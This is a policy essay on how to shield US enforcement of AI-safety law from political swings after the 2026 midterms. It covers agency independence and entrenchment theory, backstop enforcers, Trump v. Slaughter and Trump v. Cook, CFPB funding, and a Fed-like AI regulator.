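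Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. After June, Anthropic would benefit from such a process, but so would its competitors and anyone who relies on the models.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. Based on early counts, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gave them at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

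Trump could still veto it, and at the end of September he opposed federal AI legislation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. On Mesa's figures, Democrats would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives to join them if every member voted. Trump may change his mind, as he did on the review order within twelve days. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a spending bill that he wants to sign.

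Congress has other powers that don't require Trump's consent. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists investigations and the power to block nominees. Committee chairs will also be able to subpoena records, such as the unpublished rules for model reviews or the correspondence behind the Fable letter. This scrutiny could discourage another improvised order, because officials would expect to have to explain it in public.

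These powers are less useful against neglect. The Senate can reject an FTC nominee it considers too lenient, but that leaves the seat empty, and the FTC needed only two commissioners to set aside the Rytr order. Congress can offer the FTC more money, but the agency's leaders choose which cases to spend it on. If a House committee found in 2027 that the FTC had quietly closed an investigation of a frontier developer, the committee could publish its findings but couldn't reopen the case.

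## Insulation and the case for and against it

Insulation is any legal design that makes enforcement depend less on the wishes of whoever holds office. A law that required the FTC to open an inquiry after every critical safety incident would insulate enforcement, because a chair who ignored a report would be breaking the law. Giving injured users a right to sue would also insulate it, because they wouldn't need the chair's support. A higher maximum fine would not, because officials could still choose not to sue.

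### Independence, entrenchment and strictness

Independence is the best-known form of insulation. On the traditional legal view, Congress makes an agency independent of the president, mainly by limiting the president's power to dismiss its leaders. In a 2011 review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Gillian Metzger reports Rachel Barkow's reply that Congress has often worried more about pressure from industry. Barkow thinks limiting dismissal helps against that pressure but is often not enough. She also stresses guaranteed funding, limits on moving between an agency and the companies it regulates, and an agency's power to represent itself in court. An agency can have some of these features without the others, so whether it is insulated depends on who is applying the pressure.

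Entrenchment means making a rule hard to repeal. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines it more broadly, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be, and includes handing decisions to an insulated agency. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a rule can survive for decades without anyone enforcing it. If Congress could somehow pass an AI safety law that only a two-thirds vote could repeal, but the law said that the attorney general "may" sue, a reluctant attorney general could still ignore it. If an ordinary statute let users sue, officials couldn't stop the suits, but the next Congress could repeal the right.

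Levinson and Sachs also point out that a law can become entrenched by creating a group of people who will defend it, as Social Security did with its beneficiaries. Illinois's annual audits might have a similar effect, because the audit firms would lose business if the state repealed the requirement.

Insulation doesn't determine how strict an enforcer will be. If a president filled a well-protected commission with people who thought AI companies needed no policing, the next president would have to keep them. Outgoing officials do try to preserve their views this way. Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that political appointees are especially likely to hand powers to like-minded civil servants in the last months before the other party takes over.

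### Why politicians bind their successors

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed the best-known theory of how legislators control officials they can't watch. In a 1987 article, they argued that much of administrative law exists for this purpose, according to Wikisum's summary, *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. When an agency has to publish information and follow set procedures, the groups it affects can monitor it and sue if something is wrong.

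*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) distinguishes agency drift, in which officials pursue their own agenda, from political drift, in which an elected official, such as a new president, pushes an agency away from the bargain behind its statute. A fall in enforcement appetite after an election is usually political drift, and the coalition that passed the statute can't easily correct it with a new law if the person causing it has a veto.

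Their model describes an agency's cost of making a decision as

C = K(P) + f(|A − A₀|, P)

where A is the decision, A₀ is what the enacting coalition agreed on, and P is how demanding the procedures are. The agency weighs this cost against how much it likes the decision. The second term grows as the decision moves away from the original bargain, so heavier procedures discourage drift. But the first term grows with P for every decision, including the ones the coalition wanted.

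McNollgast use the model to explain the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. New Deal Democrats had opposed procedural limits on agencies while Franklin Roosevelt was president, and Roosevelt vetoed an earlier bill. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, but he had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices. His party expected to lose Congress and then the White House. Democrats now had reason to "hard wire" their policies by making agencies follow procedures that friendly judges would enforce.

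Procedures of this kind can work. Shapiro notes in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition* that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration because it had skipped required steps, as when it tried to add a citizenship question to the census. But these procedures don't always help the people a law is meant to benefit. A study of Medicare payment reform, *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected fee cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

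There is a bigger gap for enforcement, because Shapiro's examples are all decisions that officials had to announce and defend. An official who doesn't act on a complaint usually doesn't have to hold a hearing or publish reasons, and after *Heckler* federal courts rarely ask for reasons. Ordinary procedures are therefore much better at restraining overreach than at preventing neglect.

Terry Moe's 1989 theory, as summarised in Wikisum's *Moe*, holds that a group in power designs an agency knowing that its opponents may soon control it. The group therefore writes a detailed mandate, prefers professionals to political appointees and limits oversight by politicians. These protections make the agency clumsier than its creators would otherwise want. The losing side also has a say in the design, and it wants the agency to fail. Moe's examples include OSHA, where labour imposed awkward duties to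 guard against future hostile officials and business won a fragmented structure. Similar bargaining would probably shape an AI enforcement agency.

### When a coalition chooses insulation

Moe treated uncertainty about future elections as a fixed feature of democracy that pushes winners towards insulation. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, let the uncertainty vary and reached a different conclusion. In his model, two groups compete for power repeatedly. The winner of each round runs its own programme and may cancel its rival's. A group can also insulate its programme when it first takes power, in which case the programme survives permanently but delivers only a fraction α of its value.

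Suppose a group wins each round with probability γ, and its rival cancels whatever it can but doesn't insulate. A programme is worth 1 when it runs alone and β when the rival's runs beside it. Without insulation, the group's programme is worth γ per round on average, because it runs only when the group is in power. With insulation, it is worth α when the group is in power and αβ when it isn't. Leaving aside the round in which the group makes the choice, insulation pays if

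α(γ + (1 − γ)β) > γ

If β is 0.5, a group that wins 20 percent of the time should insulate even if doing so destroys almost two thirds of the programme's value, while a group that wins 80 percent of the time should insulate only if the loss is no more than about 11 percent. Weak groups therefore have the most reason to insulate. Evenly matched groups face the same calculation, so they tend to make the same choice.

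Evenly matched groups may also leave each other's programmes alone without insulation, since each expects to need the same restraint from the other soon. Suppose each group values the next round at 90 percent of the current one. This truce can then hold at even odds if β is at least 0.55, but if one group wins 80 percent of the time, β has to be at least 0.82. American presidential elections have been close enough for such a truce, but Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, so the truce did not extend to AI.

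Both Moe and McNollgast assume that later politicians will find it hard to repeal the protections. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, objects that the election an agency's designers fear may also produce a majority that can undo their work. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he found that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that political turnover was a main cause.

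However, agencies insulated from the president lasted longer. Lewis thinks this is because their policies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to abolish them. If so, an agency insulated from the president can still be quite exposed to Congress. Lewis measured survival, but an agency can survive for decades without bringing many cases.

According to Lewis, Congress insulates agencies mainly when it expects a president to disagree with it. A Congress that distrusts the president on AI therefore has a reason to insulate enforcement, but that president can veto the bill.

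### The argument in four premises

The case for insulating AI enforcement runs as follows:

1. Some AI harms outlast an electoral term.
2. Companies discount rules that they expect to go unenforced.
3. Enforcement appetite swings for reasons unrelated to risk.
4. Insulation reduces the swings at an acceptable cost.

The theft of a model's weights is a clear example of harm that outlasts an administration. A later administration can punish the developer for poor security, but it can't recover every copy. Most AI cases are very different. The FTC's 2024 sweep, for example, was largely about deceptive business claims, and a new commission could bring such cases a few years late with much less lost. Lasting harm is therefore a much stronger reason to insulate the enforcement of duties on security and serious incidents than to insulate all enforcement against AI companies.

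Companies presumably weigh a penalty by both its size and the chance of paying it. For example, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $500,000 if officials punish half of all violations, and $50,000 if they punish one in twenty. But a developer with $500 million in revenue can easily afford either sum. In Heitz and colleagues' pollution study, companies with political allies paid lower penalties but did not clearly pollute more, which also raises doubt about how much penalties affect behavior.

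But those penalties were only a few percent lower, so we can't infer much from them about companies that expect no enforcement at all. A lawsuit can also expose a developer's internal documents or stop it from selling a product, and either could cost far more than the fine. The companies Steel studied raised their lobbying spending by about a third once the SEC was investigating them, so they evidently cared what enforcers did. Frontier developers probably do too, though this evidence comes from other industries.

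Some swings in enforcement appetite are a reasonable response to risk. Officials became more interested in oversight after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a law that prevented them from reacting would have been bad. Voters may also choose a president who promised lighter regulation. Neither point explains why regulators found fewer violations in battleground states than at nearby factories across the border, or why the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after a phone call that morning. A good design would let new evidence and openly announced policies change enforcement, but make it harder for a private call to change it.

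Whether insulation reduces the swings depends on its design. Congress gave FTC commissioners removal protection in 1914, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of one without cause, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. Industry fees didn't protect the SEC's staff. A design that depends on one protection can fail all at once. The most serious objections concern the drawbacks of designs that do work.

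### Democratic accountability

If voters elect a president who promised to leave AI companies alone, an enforcer the president can't control may thwart their choice. When the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of removal protection in *Free Enterprise Fund*, it warned that diffusing power also brings "a diffusion of accountability", a passage quoted in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*. An insulated commission could spend years enforcing a policy against a developer even though most voters had rejected that policy, and voters couldn't stop it by voting someone out of office.

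Defenders of insulation can reply that the alternative is often less accountable than it looks. If the FTC drops an investigation before voters hear of it, they can't punish the president for that decision. A duty to investigate serious incidents and publish the outcome would give voters more to judge. Lisa Bressman and Robert Thompson, whose work Metzger also reviews, argue that presidents can keep substantial influence over independent agencies through formal consultation, enough to meet the demand for presidential control.

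This reply is convincing for duties to investigate and explain, because an elected official can still make the final decision and answer for it. It is weaker for a commission that chooses its own targets. An election can reasonably change the government's priorities, but it is hard to see how it could authorise officials to drop a case against a particular donor. Insulation is easiest to defend when it protects individual cases and leaves general policy to people voters can remove.

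### Early mistakes and captured agencies

AI law will contain mistakes, and insulation could make them last. California's SB 53 already has a gap, since it missed OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. The computing threshold in the state frontier laws may also miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with fewer operations. Sterk (2003) argues that letting one legislature bind later ones is undemocratic and invites abuse by special interests.

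The best answer is to protect the decision to enforce while leaving the rule easy to amend. California could require its attorney general to investigate every reported incident and still change the definition of an incident next year by an ordinary vote. This is only a partial solution, because a legislature friendly to the industry could narrow the definition until there was nothing left to investigate. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the free-market think tank AEI, suggests rules that nobody can alter for a limited time as a partial substitute for removal protection. A five-year freeze would outlast one presidential term without fixing a definition in place for a generation. Five years is still a long time in AI, so a freeze would suit a duty to report incidents better than a technical threshold.

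Capture is a harder problem, because if the staff of a protected agency come to share the industry's views, or hope to work for it, the protection keeps out the people who might correct this. *Agency Hygiene*, a 2010 response to Barkow, says that curing capture requires good information and political will, and that Congress may take a very long time to reform an agency. Removing the president's control leaves one fewer politician who could intervene.

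Companies can also get lenient treatment through politicians, as the research on donor ties suggests, so insulating an agency from politicians prevents one form of capture but not others. Barkow's limits on job moves would help with some of those. None of this guarantees that a single agency will stay honest, which is a good reason to give somebody else the power to act.

### Backstops and correlated failure

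A backstop is a second enforcer that can act when the first does not. It insulates enforcement without protecting any particular official, because a company has to worry about more than one decision-maker. It helps less when the enforcers tend to be idle at the same time.

Suppose, for illustration, that after a serious violation the federal enforcer acts with probability 0.5, a state enforcer with probability 0.6 and a private plaintiff with probability 0.5. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them acts is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. At least one therefore acts 90 percent of the time, even though none is very reliable alone.

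Now suppose that whenever the federal enforcer is idle, there is a 0.4 chance that preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) also stops the other two. Such a correlated failure, in which one cause stops several enforcers at once, is plausible because an administration that doesn't want to enforce AI rules may not want states to do so either. Without preemption, at least one of the other two acts with probability 0.8. The chance that at least one of the three acts is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 74 percent, and the chance that nobody acts has risen from 10 to 26 percent.

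| Illustrative case | Chance that at least one enforcer acts |
|---|---|
| Three independent enforcers | 90% |
| Preemption can stop state and private enforcers | 74% |
| Preemption, plus another domestic enforcer that acts half the time | 77% |
| Preemption, with any number of extra domestic enforcers | at most 80% |
| Preemption, plus a foreign regulator that acts 30% of the time | 82% |

Extra domestic enforcers can't raise the figure above 80 percent, because preemption stops all of them at once. A foreign regulator that acts less than a third of the time helps more, provided its decisions are independent of events in Washington.

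Enforcers could also fail together for reasons other than preemption. If they all relied on CAISI's tests to show that a model was dangerous, closing CAISI could weaken all their cases. Correlation can also help, since state officials may try harder if federal ones stop. If an idle federal enforcer raised the state's chance of acting from 0.6 to 0.8, the 74 percent in the example would become 77 percent. The calculation also counts any action as a success, even though a backstop enforcer might settle its case for very little.

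### The costs of overlap

Several enforcers may each spend money on the same work, such as requesting the same safety tests and hiring experts to read them. They may also issue conflicting orders. One might tell a developer to keep users' conversations so that investigators can look for misuse, while another tells it to delete them to protect privacy. Having more enforcers also makes overreach more likely. If each of three independent enforcers has a 10 percent chance of bringing an unjustified case, the developer has about a 27 percent chance of facing at least one.

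Overlap can reduce enforcement if each enforcer waits for another to act. A state attorney general with a small budget might reasonably hope that the FTC will pay for a case, while the FTC hopes the state will. Suppose that in the example without preemption, the state and private enforcers each relied on the others so much that their chance of acting fell to 30 percent. The chance that at least one enforcer acts would then be about 76 percent, so waiting would reduce enforcement almost as much as preemption would.

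A law could reduce these costs by giving one enforcer the first chance to act, requiring it to share the evidence it collects, and letting the others proceed if it hasn't acted within, say, 90 days. Without the deadline, a reluctant enforcer could block the others just by keeping its case open.

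## Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, when Congress wanted an enforcer that would not simply follow the president, it created an independent commission, the best known being the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection for FTC commissioners. Most of the commission design depended on that protection, but Congress can still use some of the other parts, and a few could help with AI oversight.

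### The parts of a commission

A fully protected commission would have all six parts in the table, but few commissions have had them all. The FTC, for instance, depends on Congress for its budget.

| Part | Pressure it should block | How politicians can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Several members | One official bringing or dropping cases alone | Choose a chair who controls the agenda |
| Staggered terms | A new president replacing everyone at once | Dismiss members before their terms end |
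| Party balance, usually a bare majority at most from one party | One party using the agency to help friends or hurt opponents | Dismiss the other party's members |
| Removal protection | Threats to dismiss a member over a case | Claim to have found a cause, such as neglect of duty |
| Its own litigators | The Justice Department refusing to file a case, or dropping one | Replace the officials who direct the lawyers |
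| Its own funds | Congress cutting the budget to stop cases | Appoint a leader who won't spend the money |

Suppose the developer that advertised safety tests nobody ran has a friend in the White House. If the agency were run by one official whom the president could fire at will, a single call from that friend might end the case. At a fully protected commission, the friend would have to persuade a majority of the members, some of them chosen by an earlier president, and couldn't threaten to fire any of them. Calling the attorney general wouldn't help either, because the commission would have its own lawyers. The EPA relies on the Justice Department to represent it in court, so the department was able to drop the case against Denka.

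Most of these parts need removal protection to work. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), pointed to the FTC. Its members serve seven-year terms, but the president dismissed two Democrats before their terms ended. A president willing to go further could dismiss everyone but the chair.

### Whether independence changed enforcement

Removal protection can keep commissioners in office whether they are eager or reluctant to enforce the law. The FTC gained its protection in 1935 through the case of William Humphrey, a commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed because he was too conservative for the New Deal. According to Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter*, Humphrey got the job in 1925 mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, and he had close ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

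Presidents influenced commissions long before 2025. Bednar (2026) notes in *Slaughter's Silence* that they often control who chairs a commission, and that the chair largely sets its agenda. Wood and Waterman found that new appointments do the most to shift an agency's output, including at independent commissions, and removal protection does not prevent presidents from making appointments.

Agency independence may have depended on custom as much as on law. Gorsuch points out that no statute protects SEC commissioners from dismissal, yet courts and presidents treated them for decades as if one did. That custom did not keep the SEC's enforcement steady in 2025 and 2026.

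Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion in *Slaughter*, argued that freeing an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress. Correia's study gives his argument some support, since having allies in Congress seems to have helped companies at the SEC. But presidential control doesn't remove pressure from Congress, which funds and questions those agencies too. Such allies also seem to have helped companies at the EPA, which the president controls.

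The Rytr order is the best evidence that removal protection could have made a difference. If the two dismissed Democrats had still been on the commission and had stood by their earlier position, the vote to set the order aside would have been 2–2 and the order would have survived. But the fifth seat was vacant, and the president could have filled it with the Senate's consent. Removal protection would therefore have delayed the reversal, perhaps by only a few months.

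Independent commissions can also overreach. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years. An administrative law judge sided with the company after a full trial. Before dropping the case, the commission vacated the judge's ruling, so that other companies couldn't rely on it. The foundation represented Leachco and opposes agency independence, so this is one side's account.

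None of this evidence isolates the effect of removal protection, because Congress did not choose at random which agencies to protect. The evidence suggests that independence slowed political changes at commissions and sometimes kept minority-party members on them, but did not keep enforcement steady.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

The Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and described the power to remove executive officers in broad terms. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it ruled that Roosevelt had broken the law by dismissing Humphrey without a listed cause. The Court reconciled the two cases by finding that the FTC exercised no executive power. It called the agency's work "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative", meaning that the FTC helped courts and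 Congress instead of the president.

That description became harder to defend as the FTC's powers grew. By 1988 the Court had acknowledged that those powers were at least partly executive. The Court struck down a double layer of removal protection in 2010 and in 2020 ended protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no cause under the statute and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's*. But the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, then ruled against her 6–3.

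Roberts starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. A president can't enforce every law alone, so he needs subordinates, and he can answer to voters for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts concludes that Congress can't take away the power to dismiss them. He also cites the first Congress, which debated in 1789 how department heads could be removed and, on his reading, accepted that the Constitution already let the president remove them.

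The Court then found it easy to conclude that the FTC exercised executive power. The agency writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Roberts counted all three as executive, and said that any agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties also exercises executive power. He wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's*, the Court overruled it.

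The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The same rule would almost certainly apply to an AI commission that fined developers or set binding safety tests.

### The dissent and the open questions

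Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution never mentions a general power to dismiss officers. In her view, the founding generation disagreed about this power, so the Court should have left the choice to Congress and the presidents who signed its bills. Congress had been creating agencies of this kind since 1887 and had relied on *Humphrey's* for 90 years.

The two sides disagree most about what makes a president accountable. Roberts thinks voters can't hold a president responsible for officials he can't dismiss. Sotomayor thinks a president who appoints commissioners, and may dismiss them for neglect or misconduct, has enough control, and that Congress may weigh any further control against the danger of partisan enforcement. Her view fits the history of enforcement better, because a president can use the threat of dismissal in a case that voters never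 hear about. But the majority's objection to her rule also has some force. Roberts asked what would stop Congress, if it only has to be reasonable, from putting the EPA or most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

The ruling leaves unclear whether Congress can protect several groups of officials from removal. The majority expressly did not decide the question for judges of specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court. It said nothing about ordinary civil servants or inferior officers, who have some authority but work under a more senior official. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) suggests that later courts could limit the decision to department heads and powerful commissions. But Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct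 control over virtually all federal employees.

Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about how presidents would use it. Congress gave commissions power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought the president wouldn't control them, and now he does. Gorsuch wrote that a business that falls out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Congress would find it hard to take these powers back because the president could veto the bill.

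*Slaughter* makes both neglect and overreach easier to coordinate in the oversight of frontier developers. The Fable 5 dispute involved only one department, but a White House that wanted to pressure Anthropic could now also direct the FTC to investigate its advertising and the SEC to question its planned share sale. It could also tell both agencies to leave a friendly company alone.

Gorsuch's own remedy is for courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate. Just Security criticises him for looking to judges more than to Congress. His approach would restrain overreach, but it could leave an AI regulator unable to respond to a danger the statute doesn't describe.

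### Why Lisa Cook kept her job

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

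The Court ruled on a narrow procedural ground. Trump had posted a demand for Cook's resignation and a link to a news article. The Court held that the statute entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The justices also said that courts can review whether a president has sufficient cause, and that the threshold is substantial and depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties.

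Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, defended the Fed's protection by looking to the 1790s. The founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency, and in 1791 Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States under directors accountable only to private shareholders. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed and could remove only five of its 25 directors. Roberts considered the Fed a modern version of these banks because commercial banks own its regional branches, Congress doesn't control its budget, and its main task is monetary policy.

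This fits awkwardly with *Slaughter* because the Fed also regulates banks and can seek civil penalties. Justice Sotomayor, who voted for Cook, asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment. Justice Barrett, who voted against Cook, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

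The Court didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left Trump free to try again. In October he set up a committee to investigate her and scheduled a White House hearing for 5 November (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). The hearing is now set for 14 December (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)). Cook has declined to take part because she considers the outcome predetermined (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide how much proof of cause they require, and even the government's best-protected officials may spend years defending their jobs.

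### Voting rules that survive dismissals

Party balance does little on its own if a president can dismiss the minority party's members. The Congressional Research Service suggests also requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members taking part in a decision) and a supermajority vote. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

These rules can make neglect worse. If a five-member commission needs four votes to open a case, a president can stop all new cases by dismissing two members and leaving their seats empty. The Senate could also block new cases by refusing to confirm replacements.

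The effect reverses if the four votes are needed to *undo* enforcement, because dismissing members then makes it harder to cancel an order or close a serious investigation. The 2–0 vote in the Rytr case would have failed under such a rule. A president can remove commissioners without the Senate but needs its approval to add them, so a law should keep existing cases running when seats are empty. It could let a simple majority of sitting members open a case but require four votes to drop one.

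Such a rule would still have gaps. A president could fill the minority party's seats with members of that party who share his views on AI. Commissioners could also leave an order in place but never enforce it. The rule would make a mistaken order harder to remove, so the law should let the developer ask a court to lift it. Judges might also object that the rule makes it hard for a new administration to change enforcement priorities, an issue *Slaughter* didn't address.

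### Tribunals and investigators

A specialist tribunal might keep its removal protection because the Court left that question undecided. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) examines whether the Tax Court and agencies that mostly judge disputes, such as the National Labor Relations Board, can remain independent. The labour board's prospects look poor because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep one of its members out of office during her lawsuit, finding that the board probably exercised considerable executive power.

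A tribunal entirely separate from the enforcer would be the safer design for AI, since Roberts counted the FTC's in-house judging as executive. It could quickly review emergency restrictions like the one Commerce put on Fable 5. It would do little about an enforcer's neglect, because it could only hear cases that someone brings. Gorsuch also raised the right to a jury trial, which could prevent a tribunal from imposing some fines.

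An agency that only investigates and publishes might be more useful. In *Slaughter* the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can assist Congress. It added that Congress may create independent agencies to help Congress with its own functions. An AI incident board could examine events such as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, publish its findings and give the evidence to state attorneys general. The attorneys general would then depend less on CAISI, which an unwilling administration could close.

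The board would have difficulty getting evidence from a company that refuses to cooperate. The Justice Department could decline to enforce the board's subpoenas if the board had to ask it to, but if the board went to court itself, a developer would argue that suing is an executive power. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies that the ruling probably affects, so limiting a board to investigations may not protect it. One option is to place the board within Congress, like GAO, and have it rely on published findings and on records that other laws require companies to keep.

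### Deadlines and published reasons

A statute can bind an official even if the president can dismiss them. If the law requires the FTC to open an inquiry within 30 days of a serious incident, that duty also binds a new chair. *Heckler* allows Congress to impose such duties.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court confined this power to specific steps that the law requires. "Open a file on each report within 30 days" would probably qualify. "Enforce the law vigorously" wouldn't. A useful statute might require three steps:

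1. The agency opens an inquiry within 30 days of receiving a critical safety incident report.
2. It decides within nine months whether it has reason to believe that the developer broke the law.
3. If it takes no action, it publishes its reasons within another 30 days, leaving out trade secrets and security details.

A court could order the agency to make the decision but couldn't dictate the answer. A law requiring the agency to sue would go further but be open to challenge, because the Court in *Slaughter* described the choice of which lawsuits to bring as central to executive power. Somebody would also need standing to enforce the deadlines. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states lacked standing to challenge federal immigration officials for making too few arrests. Congress could make standing more likely by giving people harmed in an incident a right to receive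 the agency's decision.

Published reasons would make it easier to tell whether an agency is unwilling to enforce the law or unable to. An agency that repeatedly cited a staff shortage while opening cases against smaller companies would be less credible. Officials could still give vague reasons, so the law should require them to answer specific questions, such as what evidence they obtained and whether career staff recommended a case. It could also require a log of contacts with the White House about the company. A president might resist disclosing those conversations, and courts could agree with him.

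Deadlines cost money to meet, and an agency with 20 investigators and 200 reports might meet every deadline with superficial work. Deadlines make the most sense for a small number of serious incidents, which is roughly what the state frontier laws require developers to report.

### Civil servants

Career staff can preserve evidence, recommend cases and object when a superior tells them to drop one, though they can't vote to sue a developer. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by department heads. Bednar thinks *Slaughter* is best read as leaving that rule intact. But he warns that Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates" without saying which ranks the term covers, and left out the reassurance about the civil service that Roberts's earlier opinions had included.

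The protection also has an old exception for jobs that involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that applies the exception to tens of thousands more positions. Employees who challenge a dismissal must first go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members Trump also claims the power to dismiss. In a brief for a group of senators, Pace (2026) argues that ending protection for that board would endanger the independence of every similar tribunal. Bednar says the board has already declined to apply the civil service law to some employees.

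A court ruling may come too late to return fired employees to their jobs. Bednar describes a case in which a judge found that the government had unlawfully fired thousands of probationary workers but did not reinstate them, because many had found other jobs and some of their posts no longer existed. He also cites a survey in which 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72 percent gave a similar answer to a differently worded question, but the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. An investigator who sees a case against a large donor dropped now has more reason to keep quiet about it.

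An agency that enforces AI law could reduce the damage by keeping evidence where departing staff or new managers can't lose it. A law might require the agency to deposit copies of incident reports and test results with a court, the Government Accountability Office or a state office.

### What protected funding did for the CFPB

Congress tried to protect the CFPB's funding from hostile lawmakers by letting the agency draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, instead of relying on annual appropriations. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to this arrangement by seven votes to two.

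The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already lost removal protection. In February 2025 an acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from the Fed almost in half. So a director could interrupt the funding by not requesting it, and Congress could reduce it by ordinary statute.

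The staff union and other groups sued. A trial judge blocked the bureau's dismantling in March 2025, and an appeals panel ruled for the administration in August. In December the full appeals court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case, which was still undecided at the start of 2026. By then the bureau had spent most of a year doing much less than before.

Protected funding shields an agency's capacity from cuts by Congress, but it can't make the agency's leaders willing to enforce the rules. It would work better for AI oversight if the money arrived automatically and part of it were reserved for required tasks, such as incident inquiries. A leader could still do those tasks badly, but could no longer stop them by failing to ask for money. Fees from frontier developers could fund this, though an agency that depends on a few companies for its income might hesitate to put one of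 them out of business.

### Could an AI agency resemble the Fed?

Supporters of a Fed-like AI agency can borrow much of the Court's reasoning in *Cook*. The founders kept central banks away from politicians because short-term temptations could do lasting damage. A president might likewise be tempted to let a favoured company release a dangerous model before an election, and the harm could outlast his term. Even suspected favouritism could make companies and foreign governments distrust the agency's safety findings. Roberts said the central bank need not remain "trapped in amber" and accepted that today's Fed has powers its predecessors lacked.

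The legal case against it is stronger. The Fed's exception depends on a tradition of independent central banking that dates to 1791, and independent oversight of dangerous technology has no comparable founding-era precedent. The Congressional Research Service infers that the Court may look for such precedents when it considers other agencies. An AI regulator would also mostly do work that the Court called executive in *Slaughter*. Three of the five justices in the *Cook* majority had dissented in *Slaughter* and might accept a wider exception. Nothing in either case suggests that the other two, Roberts and Kavanaugh, would.

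Commercial banks own the Fed's regional Reserve Banks, but there are thousands of banks and only a few frontier developers. If an AI agency copied the Fed's structure and those developers owned it or chose some of its directors, two or three companies could dominate it. A Fed-like structure also doesn't guarantee survival. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank of the United States' charter in 1832, partly because he couldn't control the bank, and the country went without a central bank for about 80 years.

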